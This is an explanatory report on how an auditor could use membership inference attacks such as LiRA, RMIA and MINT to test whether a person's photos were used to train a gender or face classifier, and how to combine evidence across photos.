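# Auditing whether a person's images were used to train a face or gender classifier

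## What the audit asks

Membership inference means trying to work out from a trained machine learning model's behaviour whether particular data were in its training set. People can use it to check whether a company used photos of their faces to train a model, without taking the company's word for it.

Suppose Ana has 20 photos of herself online, most of them on a social network and one on a former employer's website. A company sells a gender classifier, a program that takes a photo of a face and returns "female" or "male" with a probability. The company has never published its training data, and Ana suspects it copied photos in bulk from the social network she uses. She has no access to the company's servers, but anyone can submit a photo to the classifier and see the result. An auditor, who may be Ana or someone acting for her, wants to know whether any of her photos were in the training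 set. The classifier is the audited model, and the photos the auditor submits are the probe photos.

### How training leaves a trace

A classifier is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which turns the pixels of a photo into a probability for each label. To train one, the developer needs a collection of photos with the right label attached to each, and a measure of how wrong the model currently is. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

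average loss = (1/N) · Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ; θ))

Here xₙ is one of the N training photos, yₙ is its label, θ is the model's parameters, f(xₙ; θ) is the model's output and L is the loss, a penalty for a poor output. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If a photo of Ana is labelled "female" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.51; at 0.99 it is 0.01.

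The training program takes a small batch of photos, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss on those photos, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Then it does the same with the next batch. It often goes through the whole collection tens or hundreds of times.

Training fits the network only to the photos in its training set. A large network has enough parameters to fit accidental details of single photos, such as a lamp behind someone's head, as well as the features that faces share. It therefore tends to give the correct label a higher probability on a training photo than on a comparable new one. But it may give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a sharp frontal portrait whether or not that portrait was in the training set.

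The trace is clearest in an overfitted model, one that does much better on its training data than on other data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used Google's commercial training service to build a model that sorted shoppers into 100 types. The model was right on 99.9% of its training records and about 66% of others. In a test where half the records were from the training set, their attack was right 93.5% of the time when it labeled a record as a member of that set. Overfitting isn't the only factor, though, because the attack did less well on a model from Amazon's service that had a wider gap, 100% against about 50%.

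### Three kinds of model

How much an auditor can hope to learn depends on what the developer trained the model to do, and "face model" can refer to at least three different kinds of model.

The audit is simplest when the classifier's labels are people's names, as in a door system that identifies which employee is standing in front of it. The developer needs labelled photos of everyone on the list to train it, so if "Ana" is one of the labels, the developer almost certainly used photos of her.

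Such systems need many photos of each person, and the developer has to retrain them whenever somebody joins or leaves. *FACE-AUDITOR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to audit face recognition, gives these drawbacks as the reason companies moved to models that compare faces instead. An open-set face recognition model turns each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and two photos of one person should get embeddings that lie close together. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026) describes how a temporary last layer sorts the training photos by identity, while the loss pulls photos of the same person together and pushes different people apart. After training, the developer discards that layer and keeps the part that produces embeddings, which in that study contain 512 numbers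 per photo.

The remaining model can compare people who were never in its training set, so an auditor could misread a successful match. The match is evidence that a person was enrolled, meaning that the company stored an embedding of their face to match against, but it is almost no evidence that the company trained on their photos. A company can enrol Ana in a system trained entirely on strangers, and it can also train on her photos without enrolling her.

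Ana's gender classifier belongs to neither type. Her photos would be labeled "female" in its training set, like those of every other woman, and nothing in the loss links them as photos of the same person. Photos that look alike may still share some of any trace that training leaves in the model.

A gender classifier also gives the auditor only a single number per photo, because its two probabilities add up to one. Shokri and colleagues offered this as one reason why their attack did no better than guessing on a classifier with two income brackets. On the shopping data, where they could vary the number of types, 50.5% of the attack's "member" verdicts were correct with two types and 93.5% with 100. Some of that difference must come from overfitting, since the two-type model was right on 98.4% of new records and so had hardly overfitted. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, but both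 make a well-made gender classifier harder to audit.

### The photo and the person

Write D for the training set. Photo-level membership concerns one image file x: the photo is a member if x is in D. Person-level membership concerns a set. Write U for the photos of a person; the person is a member if U and D have at least one element in common, or in symbols

U ∩ D ≠ ∅.

One correct photo-level "yes" is enough to show that the person is a member, but a correct "no" rules out only that photo. Suppose the company used Ana's photos 9 and 14, but the auditor has only photos 1 to 5. The correct answer for all five is "no", even though Ana is a member. To reach a person-level "no" from photo-level answers, the auditor would need a correct "no" for every photo in U, including any that Ana doesn't know about.

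So it matters what U contains. Suppose the company's only picture of Ana comes from a friend's wedding album. She is a non-member if U is the 20 photos she posted, but a member if U is every photo in which her face appears. It also matters whether copies count. Developers usually cut photos down to the face before training, to 112 by 112 pixels in Öztürk and Marcel's experiments, so if U holds only the original files, then strictly speaking U and D share nothing. It makes sense to count a cropped or resized copy as the same photo, and to say so before the test.

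There are also stricter and looser ways of reading "they used my photos":

- *These exact photos.* Everything in U was in D.
- *Most of them.* More than half of U was in D.
- *Any photo of this person.* At least one was.

If the company used 2 of the 20, only the last reading is true. Ana cares about that reading, and it is what this report means by person-level membership. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) uses it for models that produce embeddings, and Chen and colleagues use it for face recognition. Both allow for an auditor whose probe photos were not used in training. *FaceLeaks* (2020) explains that with faces, people want to know whether a person's photos were used in training, and it hardly matters which ones.

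Not every study about "users" addresses this question. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, present the competing definitions as games between an auditor and a referee who trains the model. In their user-level game, the auditor receives a person's actual records and has to decide whether the whole collection was in the training set, which they point out is easier than judging one record. In a separate subject-level game, the auditor knows only the distribution that the person's records come from, which for Ana is roughly what photos of her tend to look like. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) resembles the user-level game in that it selects whole users for its training set, so each user's data is either all in or all out. Bulk copying from the web may capture only some of a person's photos. A test that does well when all 20 photos were in the training set may do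 much worse when only 2 were, because the other 18 then give results like those for a stranger's photos.

The photo-level question is older than the person-level one. Hu and colleagues trace the idea to genetics, where researchers showed that published statistics could reveal whether a particular genome was in a dataset. Shokri and colleagues brought it to machine learning classifiers. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, then extended it to people, using some of a user's writing to test whether that user's text had helped train a model. On a model that predicted the next word in Reddit comments, with over 4,000 users in the training set, their test ranked a training user above an outsider about nine times in ten. Methods for single records have kept improving, and *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a gain of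 over 25% in the share of training records detected when false alarms must be rare.

Most person-level research has studied models trained to tell individuals apart. Öztürk and Marcel list three earlier studies of this type, two on face recognition and one on voices. For a gender classifier, the auditor has to combine evidence about individual photos to judge whether the person's images were used in training.

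### What the auditor can see

Ana's auditor has black-box access, which means submitting photos and reading the classifier's output. That output may be only a label. With two possible labels, the auditor then learns only whether the classifier got Ana's gender right, which a decent classifier nearly always does. Labels alone do carry some information when a model has more classes. When Shokri and colleagues limited a 100-type shopping model to returning only the label, their attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Rounding the model's probabilities to one decimal place instead lowered the accuracy by only three points.

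Many services also return the probabilities, which researchers call confidences. A face recognition service may return a similarity score between two photos, or the embeddings themselves. More detail generally helps, but it can also make a test look more accurate than it is. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) audited models of heart signals through three interfaces: single scores, scores pooled over many recordings of one patient, and embeddings. For some of the models, the embeddings separated members from non-members almost completely. However, the non-members came from other datasets recorded on other equipment, and the researchers acknowledge that the test may have partly detected the difference between datasets.

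Grey-box access adds some knowledge of how the developer built the model, such as its architecture or training settings. With white-box access, the auditor has the model itself and can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer. A court or regulator might obtain white-box access, but a private person almost never will unless the company ships the model inside an app.

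An auditor who has the dataset D can look for Ana's files directly instead of inferring whether they were used. Finding *any* photo of her is more work, because a gender classifier's training set doesn't need names, so somebody would have to search it by face.

### Counting the errors

Short of seeing the dataset, every method ends in a membership score, a number that is higher when a photo or a person looks more like training data, and in a threshold above which the test declares "member". To find out how good the test is, researchers run it on cases where they know the truth. Suppose they try it on 1,000 people:

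| | Test says "member" | Test says "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Non-members | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The true positive rate is the share of members whom the test detects, 120 of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members whom it wrongly classifies as members, 40 of 800, or 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Plain accuracy is less useful than it looks. This test is right about 880 people in 1,000, or 88%, but a test that labelled everyone a "non-member" would be right about 80% of the same people. It also matters whether the rates are per person or per photo. The table counts people. A false positive rate of 5% per photo would mean something different, and would be much more worrying for somebody with 20 photos.

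AUC, which doesn't require a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.3, the member scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Öztürk and Marcel use AUC to measure how much information the embeddings hold overall, but they say that a test meant for actual use should be judged by its true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. An audit that may end in an accusation is such a test, and its false positive rate must be low.

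How well an attack on a gender classifier appears to work depends heavily on the measure used. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small gender classifiers on two public collections of face photos, UTKFace and FairFace, with the racial mix deliberately skewed nine to one. A photo-level attack distinguished photos used in training (members) from other photos with 64.0% accuracy on UTKFace and 75.5% on FairFace. They then ran a method designed for low false positive rates and allowed it one false alarm per 1,000 non-member photos. It detected 1.4% of the member photos on UTKFace and 1.5% on FairFace. On versions of the models retrained to reduce racial bias, it detected 0.9% and 0.6%. Commercial classifiers may well behave differently from these small networks. If all 20 of Ana's photos had been in the training set, and hers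 were typical, a test with a 1.5% detection rate would detect 0.3 of them on average.

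## Evidence from a single photo

The 1.4% and 1.5% detection rates for gender classifiers came from LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. It compares the audited model's response to a photo with the responses of reference models that the auditor has trained on known sets of photos. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced LiRA, and several stronger methods have since built on the same comparison.

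### Why high confidence proves little

A simpler test would use only p, the probability that the audited model gives to the correct label, and classify a picture as a "member" whenever p is high. Carlini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, training a model on 25,000 pictures and keeping another 25,000 as non-members. The test was right about 60% of the time overall. "Non-member" was right every time for the 1% of pictures with the lowest p, but "member" was right only 48% of the time for the 1% with the highest p, where the test should have been most reliable.

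Low confidence is good evidence that the developer didn't train on a photo, but high confidence is hardly evidence either way, because some photos are easier to classify than others. Suppose the developer trained on Ana's photo 9, in which a hat shades half her face, but not on photo 3, a sharp portrait. The classifier gives "female" a probability of 0.948 for photo 9 and 0.997 for photo 3, so ranking by confidence puts the photo that wasn't used above the one that was. But any decent classifier would give photo 3 about 0.997. If classifiers trained without photo 9 typically give it about 0.73, then its 0.948 is more suspicious than photo 3's 0.997.

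### The likelihood ratio

LiRA measures how suspicious the number is. For one photo, it works like this:

1. The auditor collects face photos similar to those the developer probably used, and trains many reference models on random samples of them. Half of the samples include the photo in question.
2. The auditor submits the photo to every reference model and converts each confidence p into a score, s = log(p/(1−p)).
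3. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the photo, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The auditor submits the photo to the audited model, calculates its score in the same way, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

The conversion in step 2, called the logit, spreads out values that crowd together near 1. A confidence of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that logits roughly follow a bell curve, while confidences and losses do not. The auditor can therefore describe each curve with just an average and a spread, which requires far fewer reference models.

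In symbols, the result is

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of a normal curve at s, μ_in and σ_in are the average and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the photo, and μ_out and σ_out are the same for models trained without it. Here are some invented figures for Ana's two photos, with every standard deviation set to 1:

| | Photo 9 (used) | Photo 3 (not used) |
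|---|---|---|
| Average score, models trained without it | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Average score, models trained with it | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Score from the audited model | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Λ | 6.0 | 0.93 |

The audited model's score for photo 9 is six times as likely if the photo was in the training set as if it wasn't. Its score for photo 3 is about equally likely either way. The odds that the company used photo 9 also depend on how likely that was before the test, so they aren't necessarily six to one. The auditor should use the ratio of these likelihoods because Neyman and Pearson proved that, if the two curves are right, no other test based on the same score detects more members at the same false positive rate.

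With 256 reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10. An attack using raw loss detected none, and Carlini and colleagues' version of the original attack by Shokri and colleagues detected 0.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, LiRA detected 27.6%. The gap between a model's performance on training pictures and new ones predicted these rates poorly. CIFAR-10 models were right on 90% of new pictures and ImageNet models on 65%, but the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack when false positives had to be very rare. A classifier that does well on new faces may therefore still expose some of the faces it was trained on.

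The full procedure takes a lot of computation because each new batch of probe photos requires new reference models. A simpler version uses only models trained without the photo, which the auditor can prepare in advance, and measures how unusual the audited model's score would be among them. Photo 9's score is 1.9 standard deviations above these models' average, and about 3% of them would score that high by chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version made at most a fifth fewer detections than the full procedure.

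Both versions depend on the reference models resembling the audited one, and Ana's auditor would have to guess the company's network design, training time and sources of photos. If the company trained for longer than the auditor assumed, its classifier might be more confident than the reference models about every photo, including those it never trained on. An auditor using LiRA would then mistake this general difference for evidence that the company trained on Ana's photo.

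### Comparing with other photos

One way to reduce that problem is to put other photos through the same comparison. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri did this in RMIA, the method they introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023). The auditor first calculates

r(x) = log(p(x) / p̄(x)),

where p(x) is the audited model's confidence on photo x and p̄(x) is the average confidence of the reference models. If the reference models average 0.84 on photo 9, then r is log(0.948/0.84), or 0.12. The auditor then calculates r for a random set of photos that were not in the training set, such as photos taken after the company released the classifier. The membership score is the share of those photos that Ana's photo beats by more than a chosen margin, γ:

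score(x) = share of photos z for which r(x) − r(z) > γ.

If photo 9 beats 930 of 1,000 photos, its score is 0.93. With a margin of zero, a non-member photo beats about half of them on average. If the audited model is more confident about everything, r rises for the other photos too, so much of the effect on the score cancels out.

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, published in September 2026, combines the two methods. It compares the photo with other photos, as RMIA does, but replaces r with the logarithm of LiRA's ratio. This adds a second sign of training, because a photo's scores tend to be not only higher but also less varied among models trained on it. The method also takes into account the size of each difference, whereas RMIA counts narrow and overwhelming wins equally. It converts each difference into a p-value, the chance that two non-members would differ by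 at least that much, and merges the p-values using the Cauchy rule, which lets a few very strong comparisons dominate.

The gain of over 25% that the study reports is relative. The table shows the share of CIFAR-100 members that each method detected with the threshold set so high that it flagged none of the non-members tested:

| Reference models | LiRA | RMIA | Pairwise likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
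| 4 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 64 | 7.2% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| 254 | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.2% |

With 254 reference models, the newer method detected 27% more members than RMIA, an increase of only 2.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate rose from 2.8% to 3.4%. Most of the improvement over LiRA came from comparing each picture with others. Adding this comparison to LiRA, using simple yes-or-no counting, raised its detection rate from 7.6% to 12.8%, and the p-values added only another 0.4 points. The newer method failed with four reference models because it had to estimate the spread of each curve from two values.

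An auditor with little computing power would therefore do better with RMIA. None of these experiments used faces. The CIFAR-100 models correctly classified 99.9% of their training pictures but only 67% of new ones, so I expect much lower detection rates on a gender classifier that handles new faces well.

### Why a gender classifier gives little evidence

Most photos of Ana are probably more like photo 3 than photo 9. A good gender classifier is already confident about almost everybody, so adding one more photo to its training set changes little. The effect on detection is easy to calculate if the two curves for a photo have the same spread:

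detection rate = Φ(d − z).

Here d is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, z is the threshold that gives the permitted false positive rate, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, z is 3.09. Photo 9 has a d of 2, so the test would detect a photo like it 14% of the time. Photo 3 has a d of 0.3, so even if the company had used it, the test would have a 0.26% chance of detecting it. RMIA has a similar difficulty, because if reference models already average a confidence of 0.995 on a photo, even a confidence of 1 from the audited model is only 1.005 times as high.

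Having only two labels makes this worse. Some attacks train a network to recognise members from the full list of probabilities, but two labels give it only one independent number. Tian and colleagues found that such networks ended up applying a simple cut-off to that number. Over more than 100 runs, the attacks that did better on members did worse on non-members, as happens when a threshold is moved. LiRA uses only the confidence in the correct label, so it loses no information directly. It probably suffers because sorting faces into two broad types is easy, and a network can do it without memorising many individual photos.

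The classifier also doesn't have to learn who Ana is. It can learn nearly everything required to classify her photos by training on thousands of other women's photos, so leaving hers out of the training set would make little difference.

Unusual photos are the likely exceptions. Carlini and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment which showed that outliers, examples unlike the rest of the training set, affect a model far more than typical examples do. A mislabelled photo could be especially revealing. If the company's file labelled one of Ana's photos "male", the classifier might have memorised that label, which other classifiers would be unlikely to give. The auditor would notice this only by calculating the score for both labels.

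Tian and colleagues' March 2025 study also tested two-label classifiers for things other than gender. The main example, which detected smiles in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photos, was right on 87.6% of test photos. A simple attack distinguished members from non-members with 59.8% accuracy, but LiRA's AUC was 0.514, barely better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 0.6% of the member photos. Another part of the paper gives 0.0% for what appears to be the same setting, so I wouldn't read much into the 0.6%. On classifiers that sorted faces into "White" and "Others", LiRA detected 0.9% of member photos on UTKFace and 1.3% on FairFace.

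Comparing a model's outputs before and after it is retrained to reduce bias can provide more evidence, because retraining shifts confidence on the training photos in a different pattern from confidence on other photos. In the study, an attack that used LiRA on the outputs of both versions detected 2.1% of member photos for the UTKFace gender classifier and 2.9% for FairFace, up from 1.4% and 1.5% with the original version alone. Ana's auditor could save the classifier's responses to her photos now and submit the photos again after an update. This would help only if the company had used her photos and the update changed the model in a similar way to retraining for bias. Even then, the test would miss about 97 of every 100 member photos.

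### Reading the model's activations

A regulator might be able to examine the model's activations instead. In *Is my Data in your AI Model?*, DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2024) proposed the Membership Inference Test (MINT) for auditors with this access. They favour testing individual photos over testing people, because someone may have consented to the use of some photos and not others.

MINT needs no reference models. The auditor obtains some photos known to be in the training set and some known not to be, runs both sets through the audited model, and trains a small network, the detector, to distinguish the activations they produce. At each layer of a face recognition model, the activations form a stack of grids, and each grid shows where in the photo a particular visual pattern appears. One version of the detector uses only the largest value from each grid, while another uses the whole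 grids.

DeAlcala and colleagues tested three 100-layer face recognition models of the same basic design. One was trained on 5.2 million photos of 91,000 people, and the other two on 17 million photos of 360,000 people. The test contained equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A detector given only the embeddings was right 75% to 78% of the time. Using the largest activations from four layers raised this to between 81% and 84%, and using the full activation grids from only the earliest of those layers gave 86% to 90%.

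The detectors learned from 50,000 known training photos and 50,000 outside photos. With only 500 of each, the whole-grid detector still reached 87% on two of the models, though it fell to 73% on the third. A developer would therefore have to hand over only a little of its data for the test to work, but it would have to be honest about what it handed over.

However, the 90% figure has the same weakness as the results for heart-signal models. The members and non-members came from different databases, so a detector could score well just by recognising which database a photo came from. To try to prevent this, the researchers cropped, aligned and resized all the faces in the same way, kept the people used to train the detector out of its test, and took the test's non-members from a database that the detector hadn't seen. But the detector had seen other photos from the members' database, so it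 could still have learned what photos from that database look like.

A follow-up experiment makes me take this possibility seriously. DeAlcala, Mancera and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Impacting Membership Inference*, trained a face recognition model that saw some photos more often than others. In each pass through the data, a quarter of the photos appeared once, and the other quarters appeared 10, 20 and 30 times. If a detector responds to memorisation, it should do better on photos the model saw more often. This table gives its accuracy with activations from different places:

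| Source of activations | 1 time | 10 times | 20 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest layer | 72% | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| Latest layer | 64% | 73% | 82% | 84% |
| All four layers | 76% | 81% | 85% | 87% |

Accuracy at the latest layer rose by 20 points, which is strong evidence of a real training trace there. Accuracy at the earliest layer didn't rise at all, though it was above 70%. The early layer probably reveals mostly differences between the databases, and the best results in the original study relied on that layer. The follow-up used the simpler detector, so it doesn't show how much of the 90% comes from such differences. A fairer test would be to train the face model on a random half of one database and use the other half as non-members.

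Other training choices mattered less. The detector was 84% accurate on the usual version of the follow-up's face model. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, raised this to 87% and hardly affected face recognition. Changing the loss function lowered detection accuracy to 81% or 82%. Training on batches of 8 photos instead of 256 lowered it to 79%, but also cut the face model's accuracy from 96.3% to 78.6%. DeAlcala and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit such effects by showing the model unauthorised photos less often than the rest, which would make them harder to detect.

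MINT's results also may not apply to Ana's case, because a face recognition model has to learn differences between individuals, which a gender classifier can largely ignore. Even if the test were still 90% accurate, with the same error rate for photos used in training and photos that weren't, it would wrongly flag one in ten photos that the company never used.

### When attacks disagree

Suppose LiRA flags photo 9. If the auditor checks the result with a different attack, or runs LiRA again with new reference models, there is a good chance that the second test won't flag the photo.

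Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, compared seven attacks on pictures of objects and on shopping and hospital records. They ran each attack six times with the same data and audited model, changing only the attack's random seed, which affects, for example, how the attack divides its data among reference models. They set every run to a false positive rate of 10%. To compare two runs, they divided the number of members that both detected by the number that at least one detected. If two runs each detect 100 members and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

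For the attacks that involve randomness, the average overlap between two runs of the *same* attack was below 0.4. The overlap between different attacks was even lower, generally below 0.1, when Wang and colleagues compared the members that each attack detected in all six runs. Stricter thresholds made the problem worse. With each run at a false positive rate of 1%, most attacks consistently detected fewer than 50 of about 15,000 members, and at 0.1%, fewer than 10.

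Much of the variation between runs came from the random division of data, and training more reference models reduced it only slightly. One attack, the raw-loss test, gave the same answers every time because it has no random step, so its consistency isn't evidence that it is accurate.

A flag on Ana's photo 9 may therefore depend partly on the auditor's random seed. An auditor who keeps trying until something flags the photo will accuse too many companies. If six runs each had a false positive rate of 10% and their errors were independent, a non-member photo would have a 47% chance of being flagged at least once. Real runs share some of their errors, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10%. A single negative result is also weak evidence, because another attack might have detected the photo.

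A flag is more trustworthy when separate runs of an attack agree on it. Wang and colleagues counted only the records that every run of an attack had flagged, in a test where half the records were members. Over 95% of the flags from LiRA and two other attacks were then correct, but the attacks missed many more members.

Some of the disagreement is useful because different attacks pick up different signs of training. Wang and colleagues combined four attacks by flagging a record if all six runs of any one attack agreed that it was a member. On CIFAR-10, this detected 5.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for the best single run. Ana's auditor could use a rule like this, but should choose the attacks, the number of runs and the threshold before submitting any of her photos. The auditor should also report every run, including those that found nothing.

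## Combining the evidence from several photos

A gender classifier usually gives little evidence about any one photo, so Ana's auditor has to combine the evidence from all 20. The auditor needs a rule for turning the 20 membership scores into one score, and a threshold for that score. The best rule depends on how the evidence is spread across the photos, because training might have left a faint trace of every photo in the model or a strong trace of just one.

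Before combining the scores, the auditor has to put them on the same scale. Photo 3's raw score was higher than photo 9's mainly because photo 3 is easier to classify. To correct for this, the auditor can measure how many standard deviations each score is above the average for reference models trained without that photo, as in the simpler version of LiRA. Photo 9 then scores 1.9 and photo 3 scores −0.1. Non-member photos average 0 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The examples below all use this scale.

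### The average score

The simplest rule is to average the photos' scores. This works best when the company trained on all the photos and each left a similar trace, because averaging reduces random variation but preserves the shared trace.

Suppose photos used in training score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than other photos, with the same spread, and the auditor will accept a false positive rate of 1%. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold for a single photo is 2.33 standard deviations above the average for other photos. A photo used in training passes it only about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for other photos, so the test is barely better than flagging photos at random.

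If the auditor averages k independent photos, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 1/√k. The gap between members and non-members is still 0.3, but it is now worth 0.3√k standard deviations:

detection rate = Φ(0.3√k − 2.33).

| Photos (k) | 0.3√k | 0.3√k − 2.33 | Members detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −2.03 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.34 | −0.99 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 75% |

The 1% is now a rate per person, however many photos the person has. To detect 80% of members, the auditor would need ((2.33 + 0.84)/0.3)², or about 112 photos of each person, where 0.84 is the value that 80% of a normal distribution lies below.

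This calculation holds only if the company used every photo and the random errors in the scores are independent. Ten photos from one birthday party provide less evidence than ten independent photos, so 16% is probably optimistic for Ana.

### The highest score and the count

Another rule keeps only the highest score. It suits cases when the model memorised one photo strongly, perhaps because it was mislabelled, and the other photos show no sign of being used in training. However, each extra photo gives a non-member another chance to get a high score by luck. With 20 independent photos, the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 3.29 to keep the false positive rate at 1% per person. Leaving it at 2.33 would wrongly flag 18% of non-members as members.

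The auditor could also count the photos that score above a lower cut-off. For example, accusing the company when at least 4 of the 20 photos score above 1.71 also gives a false positive rate of 1%. Counting works best when several photos each left a moderate trace in the model. Like RMIA, this method treats a narrow pass the same as a clear one.

This table compares the three rules for 20 independent photos at a false positive rate of 1%:

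| Rule | All 20 photos score 0.3 higher | 4 photos score 2 higher | 1 photo scores 3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16% | 30% | 5% |
| Highest score | 3% | 35% | 39% |
| At least 4 above 1.71 | 7% | 38% | 4% |

Each rule wins one column. A compromise is to average only the few highest scores.

The auditor won't know in advance which column Ana is in, but still has to choose one rule before looking at her scores, because trying all three could raise the false positive rate to nearly 3%.

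### The sum of log likelihood ratios

The rules so far treat every photo alike, although photo 9 can reveal far more than photo 3. An auditor who has calculated LiRA's likelihood ratio Λ for each photo can take this into account by adding the logarithms:

log Λ(person) = log Λ₁ + log Λ₂ + … + log Λₖ.

This is the same as multiplying the ratios. If the photos are independent and the company used either all of them or none, Neyman and Pearson's result applies again, so no other rule based on these scores does better.

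The sum gives more weight to photos that can reveal more. When a photo's two bell curves have the same spread,

log Λ = d·s − d²/2,

where s is the photo's score on the common scale and d is the distance between the curves. Photo 9, with a d of 2, gets nearly seven times the weight of photo 3, with a d of 0.3.

Suppose Ana has one photo like photo 9 and 19 like photo 3, and the company used them all. At a false positive rate of 1%, the plain average would detect her 27% of the time. Testing only the photo like photo 9 would detect her 37% of the time, because the other 19 add more noise than evidence to the average. The weighted sum separates members from non-members by √(2² + 19 × 0.3²), or 2.39 standard deviations, so it would detect her 53% of the time.

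The all-or-none assumption matters, though. If the company used only photo 9 and the other 19 photos each gave a ratio of 0.93, those 19 would lower the combined ratio from 6.0 to 1.5.

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* uses a related rule that multiplies the probabilities that each of a user's records was in the training set, also assuming that the records are independent. Unlike a likelihood ratio, a probability is never above 1, so the product falls with every record added. Five records with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. The rule therefore makes sense only for comparing users with equal numbers of records.

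### Combining p-values

The auditor may instead have a p-value for each photo, the chance that a photo the company never used would score at least as high. The classic way to combine p-values is Fisher's:

T = −2 · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

If the company used none of the photos and the photos are independent, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The auditor uses this distribution to calculate a single p-value for the person.

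Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed the Cauchy rule, which *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* uses to merge comparisons for a single photo. It can merge photos too:

T = w₁·tan((0.5 − p₁)π) + … + wₖ·tan((0.5 − pₖ)π),

combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

The weights w add up to 1, so with equal weights each of Ana's photos gets 1/20. Here is what the two rules make of two sets of p-values:

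| Ana's 20 p-values | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.2 |
| One 0.0001, the other nineteen 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.002 |

Fisher's rule responds to many slightly suspicious photos, while the Cauchy rule responds to one very suspicious photo because its tangent term grows extremely fast as p approaches zero. In the Cauchy sum, a p-value of 0.0001 contributes 3,183 before weighting, and a p-value of 0.2 contributes 1.4. In Fisher's sum, they contribute 18.4 and 3.2.

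Liu and Xie designed the Cauchy rule for genetic studies, in which only a few of many variants affect a disease and neighbouring variants are strongly correlated. They proved that the combined p-value is approximately right whatever the correlations, as long as it is small and each pair of underlying scores follows a joint normal distribution. In the extreme case where Ana's 20 "photos" were copies of one file with a p-value of 0.01, the Cauchy rule would correctly return 0.01. Fisher's rule would treat them as 20 separate pieces of evidence and return about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

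The smallest p-value belongs to the photo with the highest score, so the Cauchy rule works similarly to the highest-score rule. In *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, Long, Li and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, the Cauchy rule detects at least as much as the smallest p-value does when the number of p-values is very large. The auditor can also use it without working out how correlated the photos are.

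Under the Cauchy rule, a p-value close to 1 contributes a large negative number, so a photo at 0.9999 would exactly cancel one at 0.0001. The rule also requires very small p-values to be accurate. To measure a p-value of 0.0001 directly, the auditor would need about 10,000 photos known not to be in the training set. With fewer, the auditor has to rely on the far end of a fitted bell curve.

### Why many records can succeed where one fails

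Averaging can help a great deal when the auditor has enough records. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proved this for a simple two-label classifier in *Dataset Inference*. They wanted to help a company show that a competitor had stolen its model or training data, so their auditor owns the data and has the whole training set.

In their model, every record has some features that determine its label perfectly, plus D features of random noise with variance σ². The linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start at zero. Training goes through the m records once, adding each record's features to the weights if its label is +1 and subtracting them if its label is −1.

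The weights on the noise features are therefore a sum of the noise in all the training records. When the auditor submits one of those records, its noise partly matches the weights, because that noise is part of the sum. This moves the record further onto the correct side of the boundary between the labels, by Dσ² on average, while a new record gets no such shift. But the noise from all the other training records moves each result up or down at random, with a standard deviation of about σ²√(mD). The gap between training records and new records is therefore only √(D/m) standard deviations.

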